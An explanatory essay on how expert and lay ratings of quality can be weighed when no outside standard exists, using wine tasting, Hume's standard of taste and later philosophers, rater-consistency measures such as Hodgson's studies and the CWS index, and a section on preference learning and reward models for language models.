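# Expert and lay ratings of quality when there is no outside standard to check them against

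## Judging quality with nothing to check the judgement against

Wine competitions, art prizes, music examinations and literary awards all rely on people's ratings of quality. These ratings are the only evidence of quality in such fields, because nobody can look up the correct score for a Chardonnay. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for a correct answer that can be known independently of the raters, and these fields have none. Raters fall roughly into experts, who have training or long practice in judging the kind of thing in question, and lay raters, who do not (some studies call them amateurs or consumers). When the two groups disagree, whoever awards the medal, stocks the shop or trains a computer model on the ratings must decide whose ratings to use.

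Suppose five experts and twenty lay people taste and rate two red wines, A and B, without knowing the maker, the price, the label or anyone else's verdict. All the experts rate A higher, and all the lay people rate B higher. The organiser can have a laboratory precisely measure the alcohol, acidity and residual sugar in both wines. If B turns out to be sweeter, that may explain why the lay people chose it, but she still won't know whether that much sweetness makes a red wine better or worse, which is the point in dispute. B wins by twenty to five if she counts everyone equally, but A wins by twenty-five to twenty if she counts each expert as five lay people. She can't determine how much weight to give the experts by measuring the wines.

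Weather forecasts, unlike ratings with no outside standard, can be checked against what happens. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a summary of a book on forecasting skill, works through the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. If she gives 60% on each of ten days, a rival gives 90%, and it rains on six, she averages 0.24 and he averages 0.33. He forecast worse over those ten days, even if he has the better degree and more devoted listeners. Ten days is a short run, though, and Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that outcomes nearly always contain some luck, especially in small samples. For this reason, they cite the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's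 argument that expertise must include superior performance that a person can reproduce. Forecasts can be scored over a longer run to reduce the effect of luck.

No later outcome will show whether a wine taster's rating was right. In *Noise*, a book about unwanted variation in human judgement, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call people in this position respect-experts, because their standing rests on the regard of their peers and not on outcomes. Their examples include wine tasting, essay grading, film reviewing and criminal sentencing. They do not mean the term as an insult. Respect-experts have usually absorbed the norms of a profession and spent years applying them, and they can explain their verdicts fluently and confidently. None of this guarantees that their judgements are good, or even that they will agree with one another. Claims adjusters at an insurance company described in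 the book easily agreed on a checklist of what matters in a claim, but differed widely in what they thought the claims were worth.

We can test whether experts' regard for their peers tracks skill only where questions have known answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of such questions. The experts' views of one another were consistent, but the resulting ranks were a poor guide to performance. The finding does not apply directly to wine, where there are no known answers, but it does make it harder to assume that a profession's esteem for its members reflects their ability.

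Some people who recruit experts therefore examine the reasoning instead. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method for building automated evaluators from panels of experts. Every candidate works through cases with preset scores and ambiguous cases, and the recruiters look at how thorough and disciplined the reasoning is, not whether the answers match their own. This seems sensible, though careful reasoning doesn't make a wine score correct. Many researchers do less. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the word, counted 51 publications that gave no explicit definition of expertise. Depending on the paper, "the experts preferred A" may refer to board-certified specialists or to people the researchers simply called experts.

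### What a rater may mean by a rating

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also describe a panel of political analysts who disagree about what caused a diplomatic crisis, and point out that at least some of them must therefore be wrong. This inference works because the analysts are all answering the same question, and it is not obvious that the twenty-five tasters are.

A taster who rates one wine above another may mean that she enjoyed it more. She may instead mean that it is better by the criteria that winemakers, merchants and critics have built up, or she may be predicting that most customers would choose it. A reader can't tell from a score of 17 out of 20 which of these judgements she made.

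Wineanorak's *Personal preferences versus professional evaluation*, an essay by a wine writer, argues that many quarrels in the wine trade come from confusing personal liking with professional evaluation. The writer imagines ranking twenty Pinot Noirs from Central Otago, New Zealand, for quality. He could defend his order, but a colleague could tell him it was wrong, perhaps because he had missed unbalanced oak or slightly too much volatile acidity. They could then discuss the wines and produce a joint ranking more robust than either of their own. If an ordinary drinker ranks the same wines by how much she likes them, nobody is in a position to correct her. The essay explains well why only the professional ranking is open to correction. It also claims that a skilled colleague would probably arrive at a similar ranking before any discussion, but this is the writer's hunch, which a tasting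 could test.

A supermarket buyer's prediction that customers will prefer wine A can be checked against what customers actually prefer, much as a forecaster's prediction can be checked against what happens. But this check shows only which wine people like, not which wine is good.

The organiser can now run her tasting again with a more precise question. If she asks all twenty-five which wine they enjoyed more, the experts can truthfully answer A and the lay people B without contradicting each other. She has learned that people with different drinking histories enjoy different wines. If she asks instead which wine is better by the standards of the trade, the groups do contradict each other, and the experts have the stronger claim because they know the standards, while most of the lay people are guessing at them. Whether anyone outside the trade should care about those standards is a separate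 question, long pressed by critics of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who rested the standard of taste on practised judges. If she asks which wine a hundred wedding guests will prefer, the groups contradict each other again, but she can check their answers at the wedding. If seventy guests choose B, the lay people were right and the experts were wrong, whatever the trade thinks of B.

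But suppose she asked only "Which is better?", and the experts took this as a question about trade standards while the lay people took it as a question about enjoyment. The scores would be the same, but the two groups would not be disagreeing, because A can be the better wine by the trade's criteria even if twenty people would rather drink B. She can check by asking everyone both questions. If the lay people readily agree that A is probably the finer wine, the dispute was over the wording. If they have learned the trade's criteria and still rate B higher by them, a real disagreement remains to be explained.

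Cardebat and Livat (2016), in *Wine experts’ rating*, treat wine as a cultural good, like a film, and include the experts' own preferences in their analysis of the scores. They argue that differences of taste between experts can help buyers, who may look for a critic whose palate resembles their own. On this view, a published score is partly a professional evaluation and partly a report of what the critic enjoys.

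Some practices also lack a single standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, a 2026 paper on experts' evaluations of business proposals, argues that experts can apply different but equally reasonable standards, giving different weights to novelty, technical plausibility and market need, so a single stable expert standard may not exist. An organiser who asks five experts to judge "professional quality" may therefore get five different answers, each based on a reasonable professional standard. Averaging them would not bring her closer to a correct answer, because the experts are not estimating the same thing.

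### What an organiser can measure from the ratings alone

Even without an outside standard, the organiser can learn a good deal about her tasters. She can serve each wine twice, in random order and without telling them about the repeats, and collect scores out of 20.

Consistency is how closely a rater's scores agree when they rate the same thing again. Discrimination is how far their scores differ between different things. A useful rater needs both. For example, three tasters each score two wines, A and B, twice. The first gives A 17 and then 16, and B 13 and then 14, so the scores differ by one point for the same wine and by an average of three points between wines. The second gives 15 every time, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between the wines. The third gives A 18 and B 11 in the first round, which suggests an ability to tell them apart, but reverses their order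 in the second by giving A 12 and B 17.

Consensus is how far different raters agree with one another. In the invented case, the experts all agree and the lay people all agree, but the two groups prefer opposite wines, so consensus within a group cannot decide between them. Low consensus is also hard to interpret, because ratings combine shared taste, private taste and wobble. Private taste is stable but peculiar to one person, while wobble changes from one tasting to the next. If a taster prefers B once while everyone around him prefers A, he may have a private taste for B or may only have been tired, and the organiser cannot tell which from a single round of scores.

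Validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. The organiser can work out consistency, discrimination and consensus by comparing ratings with one another. To work out validity, she would have to compare the ratings with the quality itself, and she has no access to quality by the standards of a practice except through more ratings. Suppose all five experts went to a school that taught them to reward heavy oak. They would repeat their scores, separate the wines sharply and agree with one another, whether or not heavy oak makes a wine better. Good consistency therefore does not establish validity, but poor consistency counts against it, because a taster who reverses himself between rounds cannot have measured the wines well both times.

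The same problem arises when the raters are machines. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a 2026 study of an AI dental hygiene coach, screened several large language models in stages as candidate judges of the coach's answers. According to the study, this screening cannot show whether any judge is correct. It proposes comparing the models with a human expert next, but warns that the expert may not be completely right either. Such a comparison can establish that a model judges as a trained person would, but this is still agreement between raters, even if one of them is better qualified.

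When raters predict what other people will choose, the organiser can check the validity of their ratings against what those people went on to choose.

### Preference learning

Developers of language models face the organiser's problem on a much larger scale. They can check a model's output when it is arithmetic or code, but not when it is a poem. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train such models, Nathan Lambert says that they use preferences "when there is no right answer". He gives two models the same request, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks his audience which result is better.

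Preference learning is training a model on people's choices between alternatives, so that it predicts or produces what they choose. It usually begins with pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one, because people can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. The choices arrive as wins and losses, however, and the training needs a number. Developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each output a score, r, and makes the probability that a rater chooses A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

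P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If output A scores 1.5 and output B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Raters should therefore choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another output's score.

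A reward model is a model, usually a neural network, that takes in a request and an output and returns such a score. Developers fit it to the raters' choices by adjusting it to make those choices as probable as possible. In the example, the reward model gets a small penalty if a rater picks A (−ln 0.73, about 0.31). If the rater picks B, the penalty is larger (−ln 0.27, about 1.31), and the adjustment then raises B's score and lowers A's. After enough pairs, the reward model can score outputs that no rater has seen. The developers then have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and alter the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They can repeat this many times without the raters.

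Lambert is uneasy that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, while also reflecting the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising one quantity. He thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that developers collect. People's preferences change over time, depend on how the comparison is framed, and can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce a circle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.

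The formula has a term for A and a term for B but none for the person choosing between them, so the scores depend on whose ratings developers use. If the twenty-five tasters had been comparing two poems, a reward model fitted to the experts would score A higher, while one fitted to the lay people, or to everybody with one vote each, would score B higher. A language model would learn to write differently depending on which reward model it was trained with, so the choice of raters helps determine what it treats as good. This hardly arises in mathematics, where developers can rank a correct solution above an incorrect one without consulting anybody's taste.

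How raters interpret the question also matters. Lambert leaves open whether raters follow developers' instructions or their own values. A rater asked to choose the better poem by literary standards may instead choose the one she enjoyed, judging by enjoyment as the lay tasters did with the wine, and the recorded choice would not show this.

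## Arguments for taking experts, the public or each person as the standard

If the organiser asks which wine is better, rather than which one people enjoyed, she needs a reason to let one group's answer stand for everybody's. The best-known argument for choosing the experts comes from Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume opposes the view that looking for the real beauty of a poem is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness of a dish. On that view, a feeling, unlike an opinion about a matter of fact, refers to nothing outside itself. A thousand people can therefore have different feelings about the same poem and all be right, whereas if they hold different opinions about a fact, only one of them can be right.

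Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the person and not a quality of the object. He denies that this makes all tastes equal, because nobody believes they are when the works being compared differ greatly in quality. He likens calling John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, the equal of Milton to calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He considers it just as absurd to put John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, but later critics have generally ranked Bunyan higher.

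Hume argues that some qualities naturally please people, but that most people are in no condition to feel their effect, much as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours. A true judge, he says, has five marks. The judge has delicacy, so he notices and responds to small ingredients in a mixture. He has practice in the art and has gone through the particular work more than once, because first impressions are confused and some showy works please only at first. He has compared many works, whereas a person who knows only common ballads may admire them for lack of anything better. He is free from prejudice, so he sets aside friendship or rivalry with the author and judges the work from the position of its intended audience. He also has good sense, which he needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.

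Few people have all five marks. Hume takes the joint verdict of those who do as "the true standard of taste and beauty", but he gives no rule for combining their verdicts when they disagree. He also thinks that no standard can settle some disagreements, in which neither side is at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and people warm more easily to characters from their own time and country. If the five experts prefer wine A because they are old and the twenty lay people prefer B because they are young, his essay gives the organiser no grounds for siding with the experts.

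To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza tasted wine from a barrel that was reputed to be old and good. Both said the wine was good, but one said it tasted slightly of leather and the other said it tasted slightly of iron. People laughed at both. When somebody emptied the barrel, there was an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key shows that the kinsmen had noticed something real, but not that the wine was otherwise good, as both of them claimed, or that a trace of iron makes a wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, a defence of the essay, notes that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather and iron with a judgement of the wine's quality. Each kinsman also missed what the other had tasted. Someone comparing their notes before the barrel was emptied would have seen two experts each reporting a fault that nobody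 else could find.

In Hume's story, two kinsmen are laughed at for tasting leather and iron in a wine, until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Wine competitions have no equivalent check on ratings of quality. An organiser could test the raters' delicacy by adding a measured trace of something to one glass and seeing who notices, but nothing found in a barrel could show that one wine is better than another. Hume saw part of this difficulty. He writes that the kinsmen's taste would have been equally delicate "though the hogshead had never been emptied", only harder to prove. He is right that people can have a skill they cannot prove. But without the key, the people who laughed would have had no good reason to stop, and an organiser choosing raters is in their position.

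Hume's substitute for the key is a set of general rules of art, which he derives from what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Suppose a critic sees no fault in a painting. His opponent states a rule, shows him that it explains his own reactions to other paintings, and shows that it applies to this one. Hume thinks the critic must then admit that he lacks delicacy. Windsor imagines such an argument in London's National Gallery, where one visitor points out that a disciple's receding hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. Windsor adds that "must" is too strong, since odd proportions may be a blemish in a baroque painting but not in a cubist one. Such rules also cover only one feature at a time. A visitor who has learned about the hand still doesn't know how good the whole painting is, so Hume needs judges as well as rules.

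### Finding good judges without already knowing what is good

Philosophers have accused Hume of circularity since at least 1938. Peter Kivy gave the standard statement of the charge in a 1967 article, which Windsor discusses at length. The charge is that good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those who have the five marks, and people who have the five marks turn out to be those who approve good works. Suppose the organiser asks a merchant how to recognise a good taster, and he tells her to look for people who prefer good wines. She learns nothing if she then asks which wines are good and he tells her to consult good tasters.

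Kivy tried to break the circle by considering the marks one at a time. An organiser can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice without knowing which works are good, for example by seeing whether a critic follows an argument or changes his verdict on learning that a friend wrote the book. Kivy thought that practice and comparison did depend on knowing good works. For delicacy, he proposed an indirect sign, which Hume had elsewhere called "delicacy of passion", a tendency to feel life's good and bad fortune very strongly. Kivy suggested that people who have it probably have delicate taste too.

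Windsor thinks Kivy misidentified which of a critic's qualities is hard to check. Practice and comparison require only experience of a wide range of works, including bad ones, since a critic who had met only masterpieces could not judge how bad a bad work is. The organiser can therefore check both without deciding which works are good. Delicacy of taste is harder to check, and Kivy's indirect sign of it, delicacy of passion, doesn't help. Hume advised people with delicate passions to cultivate their taste as a remedy for their sorrows, and they would hardly need this advice if the two usually went together. Someone who weeps at bad news may also miss a weak line in a poem.

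Two other defences accept the circle. Jeffrey Wieand argues that true judges might exist, and their verdicts might settle what is beautiful, even if nobody could identify them. This may be so, but it doesn't help an organiser who has to choose judges. James Noxon argues that the circle simply describes history, because connoisseurs preserved the great works and earned their standing by appreciating them. Windsor replies that Hume wanted to justify preferring some tastes to others, and explaining how connoisseurs gained their standing does not show that they deserve it.

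Windsor's own solution starts from works that have lasted. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome and, two thousand years later, in Paris and London. We can know this without first deciding who the true judges are. We can then derive rules from such works, use the rules to find people with delicate taste, and ask those people about other works. This avoids circularity if the long-term public really is independent of the judges.

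That is a large assumption. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit a critic, Roberto Longhi, with his revival. Windsor answers that it does not matter who starts the admiration, provided it becomes general and lasts. But Hume writes that the influence of people with delicate taste spreads their approval, and that many others enjoy a fine stroke only when somebody points it out. If so, a lasting reputation partly reflects what critics persuaded people to admire, and anyone who measures reputations to check critics will meet the same problem.

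The test of time can still help an organiser whose works are new. She could test candidate raters on old poems of known reputation and have those who do well judge the new poems. The candidates must not recognise the old poems, because they could then repeat the reputations they have heard. She also has to assume that skill with old poems carries over to new ones, which is doubtful when a new poem breaks the rules she derived from the old. The method is even weaker for wine, because drinkers use up each vintage, even though a vineyard's reputation may last for centuries.

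Even if we found people with the five marks, we would still need to know why these are the right marks. Hume says everyone agrees that such a character is valuable, but Windsor offers cases that cast doubt on the list. People too intoxicated to have much good sense may best appreciate some dance music, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for refusing to study a painting before giving his verdict. A judge may also need courage, which is not on the list, to praise what everyone around him despises. Windsor's remedy is to allow several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own good works and kind of good judge. This is more plausible than one standard for all humanity, but it weakens the experts' claim, because the five experts may be the right judges of wines made for collectors and have no authority over wines made for weddings.

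### Why anyone else should follow the judges

Suppose the organiser has found true judges and they all prefer A, but the twenty lay people still enjoy B. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. He called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) outlines Levinson's view that an artwork's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, which are works that have stood the test of time. Levinson uses these definitions to explain why other people should care what ideal critics like. Works that have pleased people across centuries and countries evidently offer something unusual, and the people who get the most from them are likely to be good at finding similar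 rewards elsewhere. Anyone who wants such rewards therefore has reason to follow their lead and develop a taste like theirs.

This gives a lay drinker a reason to be curious about A. The reason is stronger the less time, money and effort she would need to learn to enjoy A, and the more likely she is to succeed. If she would need five years of classes, and might still prefer B at the end, she could sensibly decline. The masterpieces are evidence that people who can appreciate them are greatly rewarded, but not that she would become one of those people.

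Levinson himself later raised another worry. If all ideal critics prefer the same works, a person who comes closer to the ideal loses the preferences that made her taste her own. He replied that ideal critics would still have different histories, could choose differently among works of equal value, and would experience the same works differently. Riggle finds these replies weak, because Levinson had defined a person's "aesthetic personality" as a set of preferences. A history is not a preference, and choosing Warhol over Motherwell today may only reflect a mood. And if two critics' experiences differed deeply, we would expect their preferences to differ too, since people's experiences give them reasons for their preferences.

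Riggle then doubts whether the worry threatens the ideal at all. A person may have a practical reason to believe something false, but belief should still aim at truth. Similarly, a drinker may have good reason to keep her unusual taste without being the right person to award the medals.

Levinson's answer would be more convincing if people who had trained their taste turned out to be better off for it. The second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) proposes a way to find out. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority of them decides. Mill was comparing intellectual pleasures with bodily ones, so applying his test to two red wines extends it. The test is attractive because the organiser needs no masterpieces or rules to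 use it. Presumably the experts once enjoyed simple wines like B and then learned to enjoy A, whereas most of the lay people know only B.

But the experts may no longer know the pleasure that B gives. Hume writes that a great inferiority of beauty causes pain to someone used to the best. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher Nguyen describes this happening to him with food. He was happy with fast food and frozen dinners until he discovered subtler cooking on a trip. When he came home to his small town, burgers and fish sticks had lost their appeal, and he had to travel a long way to eat well. He believes that his life with food improved in important ways. Perhaps it did, but he can now report only his memory of enjoying the burgers, and when he enjoyed them he had not yet tasted the subtler cooking.

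Mill held that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer the higher. He acknowledged that many people who love noble things in youth sink into laziness later, but he did not count them as evidence against his view because he thought they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures. He doubted that anyone who had stayed equally susceptible to both kinds had ever calmly preferred the lower. Mill applied this reasoning only to people who had lost the capacity for higher pleasures. But if losing a capacity disqualifies them as judges, it should also disqualify a wine taster who can no longer enjoy a sweet red.

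Selection causes a separate problem. Suppose a hundred people who like sweet reds start a course on dry ones. Twenty come to prefer dry reds and finish the course, and the other eighty don't take to them and leave. If the organiser consults only those who finished, Mill's test seems to give a unanimous result for dry reds, even though most of the people who started don't prefer them. Mill could reply that the eighty left before they knew dry reds properly, and he may be right about some of them. But if people stay on the course because they like dry reds, and the organiser counts only those who stay as competent, her competent judges will prefer dry reds whatever the wines are like.

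She could improve the test by assigning people to the course at random, asking everyone who started it, and paying extra attention to those who can still enjoy both wines. Experiments that expose people to unfamiliar art come closer to this than a poll of connoisseurs does. Without such evidence, the experts may prefer A because of what it offers, because they have lost the ability to enjoy the other wine, or because people who liked A were more likely to stay long enough to become experts.

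### The claims of the public and of each person

The view that Hume set out to resist still has defenders in modified forms. Kölbel (2016) argues in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* that whether a judge is correct to call something beautiful or tasty can depend on her personal features. He also tries to explain why there still seem to be experts on some aesthetic questions. On an account like this, an expert's rating could be correct for him and useful to people who resemble him in the relevant ways, but a lay drinker who doesn't resemble him would not be wrong to ignore it.

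Subjectivism doesn't imply that the majority should decide, though people sometimes infer that it does. If each of the twenty-five tasters is right about what he or she enjoys, twenty of them have no more authority over the other five than the five have over them. Subjectivism supports giving each person a separate answer, as a shop assistant does when he asks a customer what she usually drinks.

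The argument for the public needs another premise. One candidate is fairness. Wedding guests have to drink the one wine the organiser chooses, so it seems fair to give each of them a vote. Another is that a large and varied public may be less likely than a small profession to share one fashion. Hume relied on the public too, since his rules got their authority from the applause of many ages and nations. A single evening's vote is much weaker evidence, because it may only reflect a current fashion. But if the public preferred B for two hundred years while successive generations of experts preferred A, someone who accepted Hume's test of time would have to start doubting the experts.

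The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a reason to doubt experts' judgments of quality. For *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. Their tastes in music, pictures, food and furniture followed their education and social class. For example, university teachers were more likely than manual workers to favour Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to favour *The Blue Danube*. People with more schooling were also more likely to say that subjects such as cabbages could make a beautiful photograph. Bourdieu argued that children in educated families absorb such preferences at home and that schools then reward them. In his view, these children grow up to regard their taste as a natural gift, and it sets them apart from people who lack it.

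The link Bourdieu found between class and taste bears on Hume's marks, because practice and comparison take leisure and money. It doesn't show that expert taste is mistaken. Children of educated families also tend to do better at algebra, and that doesn't make their answers wrong. But a teacher can check algebra, whereas the organiser cannot rule out that her experts have merely learned to like what people of their class like. If experts from very different backgrounds still preferred A with the label and price hidden, Bourdieu's explanation would look less likely. His surveys describe one country in one decade, and the link may be weaker elsewhere.

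Nguyen defends each person's judgement on different grounds. He accepts that aesthetic judgements can be correct or incorrect, and that experts may be more reliable. Yet he notes that it seems wrong to settle an argument about a film by pointing out that 83% of critics liked it, even though we defer to experts in science all the time. He explains this by comparing art appreciation to a game. A marathon runner aims at the finish line, but taking a taxi there would miss the point. Similarly, we aim at correct judgements about art because the attempt makes us look closely, interpret and look again. The value lies mainly in this activity, which he calls engagement, and a person who adopts an expert's verdict skips it.

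Nguyen's example is an imaginary museum visitor, Brandon, who looks at every painting the audio guide names, finds every detail it mentions, and accepts its judgement once he sees what it describes. He never looks for anything else or forms an opinion without a guide. His judgements may well be accurate, and they rest on first-hand experience, but Nguyen thinks he misses a large part of aesthetic life because he never directs his own attention.

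Brandon would also be a poor choice of rater because, as Nguyen mentions when he discusses science, agreement among experts is valuable only if they have reasoned independently. Twenty visitors who follow the same audio guide will agree, but their ratings amount to a single opinion. An organiser should therefore want raters who judge for themselves, even if she cares only about the result and not about their aesthetic lives.

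On Nguyen's argument, experts are still good guides to which films and restaurants deserve attention, and when they disagree with us, we have reason to look again. If a musically sensitive friend says that a rap album I find dull has a profound groove, I should listen again, but I shouldn't adopt her verdict before I hear the groove. Nguyen also allows art historians to defer to others when they trace a style from place to place, because they need correct answers for further work. An organiser awarding medals seems closer to the historian than to the museum visitor, since she needs a result. The argument gives her little help in deciding whose ratings to use, but it does suggest that drinkers should treat the medal as a recommendation.

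Philosophers still dispute whether engagement explains all this. *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that the account gets the value of aesthetic beliefs wrong and conflicts with the limits we place on taking other people's word about art. In the later *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) says that we avoid experts' testimony about art because we have adopted social norms against using it, not because it is unusable. If he is right, an organiser can use expert ratings as evidence about quality even though a museum visitor should not let them replace her own looking.

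### What each position asks an organiser to collect

These positions would send the organiser to different people with different questions.

| Position | Whose answer counts | The rating to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's true judges | People with all five marks, taken together | Blind ratings of quality from screened judges, each working alone |
| Levinson's ideal critics | People who fully appreciate works that have lasted | Ratings of new works from people who judged unfamiliar old works well |
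| Mill's competent judges | People who know both pleasures and can still feel both | Choices between A and B from everyone who began the training, including those who gave it up |
| Subjectivism | Each person, for herself only | Each person's ratings of enjoyment, kept separate from other people's |
| The public as standard | Everyone the choice affects | Choices from a random sample of the intended audience, with one vote each |
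| Bourdieu's suspicion of experts | No group by default | Blind ratings from experts and lay people, with a record of each rater's schooling and family background |
| Nguyen's engagement | Each person, through her own effort | Reports of whether people returned to a recommended work and found more in it |

Someone who takes Hume's judges as the standard can test candidates for each quality he requires. Passing those tests would not show that a candidate's ratings are valid, just as consistency in the ratings would not.

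| Mark of a true judge | Something the organiser can test |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | Whether the rater notices a small, measured difference between two glasses, or a small change to a poem |
| Practice | Whether raters with more experience of this kind of work give steadier ratings when they meet the same work again |
| Comparison | How wide a range of works, good and bad, the rater has judged |
| Freedom from prejudice | Whether the rating changes when the rater learns the maker, the price or another person's verdict |
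| Good sense | Whether the rater can explain how the parts serve the work's purpose, and can find a contradiction planted in a story |

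## Testing whether a rater repeats his own verdicts and tells things apart

The simplest way to test a wine judge's consistency is to serve him the same wine more than once without telling him. Robert Hodgson did this with between 65 and 70 expert judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008, and reported the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three glasses poured from one bottle. Any difference in a judge's scores for those three glasses had to come from the judge or from the circumstances, such as the wine he had tasted just before.

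About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal band. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze in one glass and a gold in another, or ranged even more widely. The rest fell in between. The medal bands exaggerate some of this inconsistency, because a judge whose scores are close to the border between bronze and silver can change the medal by moving one point. But a judge who goes from bronze to gold has crossed the whole silver band, so the borders can't explain the difference.

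The judges repeated their verdicts more reliably on wines they disliked than on wines they liked. A competition may therefore be better at rejecting wines than at choosing among the good ones, although wineries enter mainly to win the top medals.

Hodgson also applied analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores by source, to every panel. He concluded that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on wine quality. The word "quality" overstates what the method can show. It can show that a panel's scores depended on the wine and not on the judge, but not that the judges rewarded the right differences between the wines.

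A single test with three glasses of one wine is too small to show which judges a competition should invite back, because luck alone will make some judges look steady in any given year. To select judges this way, an organiser would need to give them many more repeats than Hodgson did, preferably on several days.

### How much of a score is wobble

One way to measure consistency is to correlate a judge's first and second ratings of the same wines. A correlation of 1 means that the second ratings follow the pattern of the first exactly, and 0 means that the first ratings don't help predict the second.

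To interpret values in between, suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, which reflects how the judge generally rates that wine, and wobble. The correlation between two rounds is then the stable part's share of the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). Wobble makes up half of the variance in a judge's scores at a correlation of 0.50 and a tenth at 0.90.

The correlation between a judge's repeated scores also depends on how varied the wines are. If the stable and random parts of his scores each have a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/8, or 0.50. If he tastes a more varied set of wines and the stable variance rises to 12, the correlation becomes 12/16, or 0.75, even though the random variance is still 4. He will therefore look less consistent with thirty similar Chardonnays than with a mixed set of wines, and a comparison between experts and lay people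 is fair only if both groups taste the same wines.

If the experts prove steadier than the lay people in such a comparison, the organiser has a reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on Hume or on the standards of the trade. One score per rater would then reflect the experts' own opinions more reliably than the lay people's. But if she wants to know what lay people enjoy, she would do better to collect more ratings from them than to rely on steadier experts, since averaging reduces the effect of each rater's inconsistency.

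### Putting consistency and discrimination together

A competition that selected judges only for consistency would favour the taster who gives every wine 15. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau therefore combined consistency with discrimination in a ratio, which they called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS:

CWS = variance between different items / variance within repeats of the same item

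The first three tasters below are the imaginary ones from the earlier example, who scored wines A and B twice. The fourth is new.

| Taster | Scores for A | Scores for B | Variance between wines | Variance within repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17, 16 | 13, 14 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Second | 15, 15 | 15, 15 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Third | 18, 12 | 11, 17 | 1 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 15.5, 15 | 15, 15 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 |

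The first taster's average is 16.5 for A, 13.5 for B and 15 overall. Each wine's average is 1.5 from the overall average, so the two squared distances of 2.25 add up to 4.5. We multiply by 2, because each average rests on two scores, and divide by the number of wines minus one, which is 1, to get a variance between wines of 9. Within each wine, every score is half a point from that wine's average. The four squared distances of 0.25 add up to 1, and we divide by the number of scores minus the number of wines, which is 2, to get 0.5. The index is 9/0.5, or 18.

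The fourth taster's variance within repeats is only an eighth of the first's, so the organiser would prefer him if she looked at consistency alone. But he barely separates the wines, and the small difference between his averages is no larger than the variation in his repeat scores would produce. A taster who can't tell the wines apart will usually have an index somewhere near 1 in a test with plenty of wines and repeats. The index can't be calculated for the second taster, because his perfect consistency makes the denominator zero. The organiser can reject him without it, since his scores don't distinguish between the wines at all.

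Two wines are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test, because a taster whose scores were pure noise would still reach an index of at least 18 about one time in twenty. With more wines, each tasted twice, a correlation of r between the two rounds of scores corresponds to an index of roughly (1 + r)/(1 − r). A correlation of 0.50 gives an index of about 3, and one of 0.90 gives about 19.

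In a second paper, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested a pass mark based on a different measure, Cohen's weighted kappa. It compares the gap between a judge's two verdicts on the same wine with the gap expected by chance, and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. If a judge's two medals for the same wine differ by 0.3 of a band on average, and pairing his medals at random would give an average difference of one band, his kappa is 1 − 0.3/1, or 0.7. A judge who gives nearly everything silver gets little credit for repeating himself, because most of his medals would match by chance.

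Hodgson proposed 0.7 as the minimum for an expert wine judge. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study would have met it, and the same was true in a study by Gawel and Godden (2008). A competition could reasonably choose a different minimum, but it would have to be much lower for most of these judges to pass.

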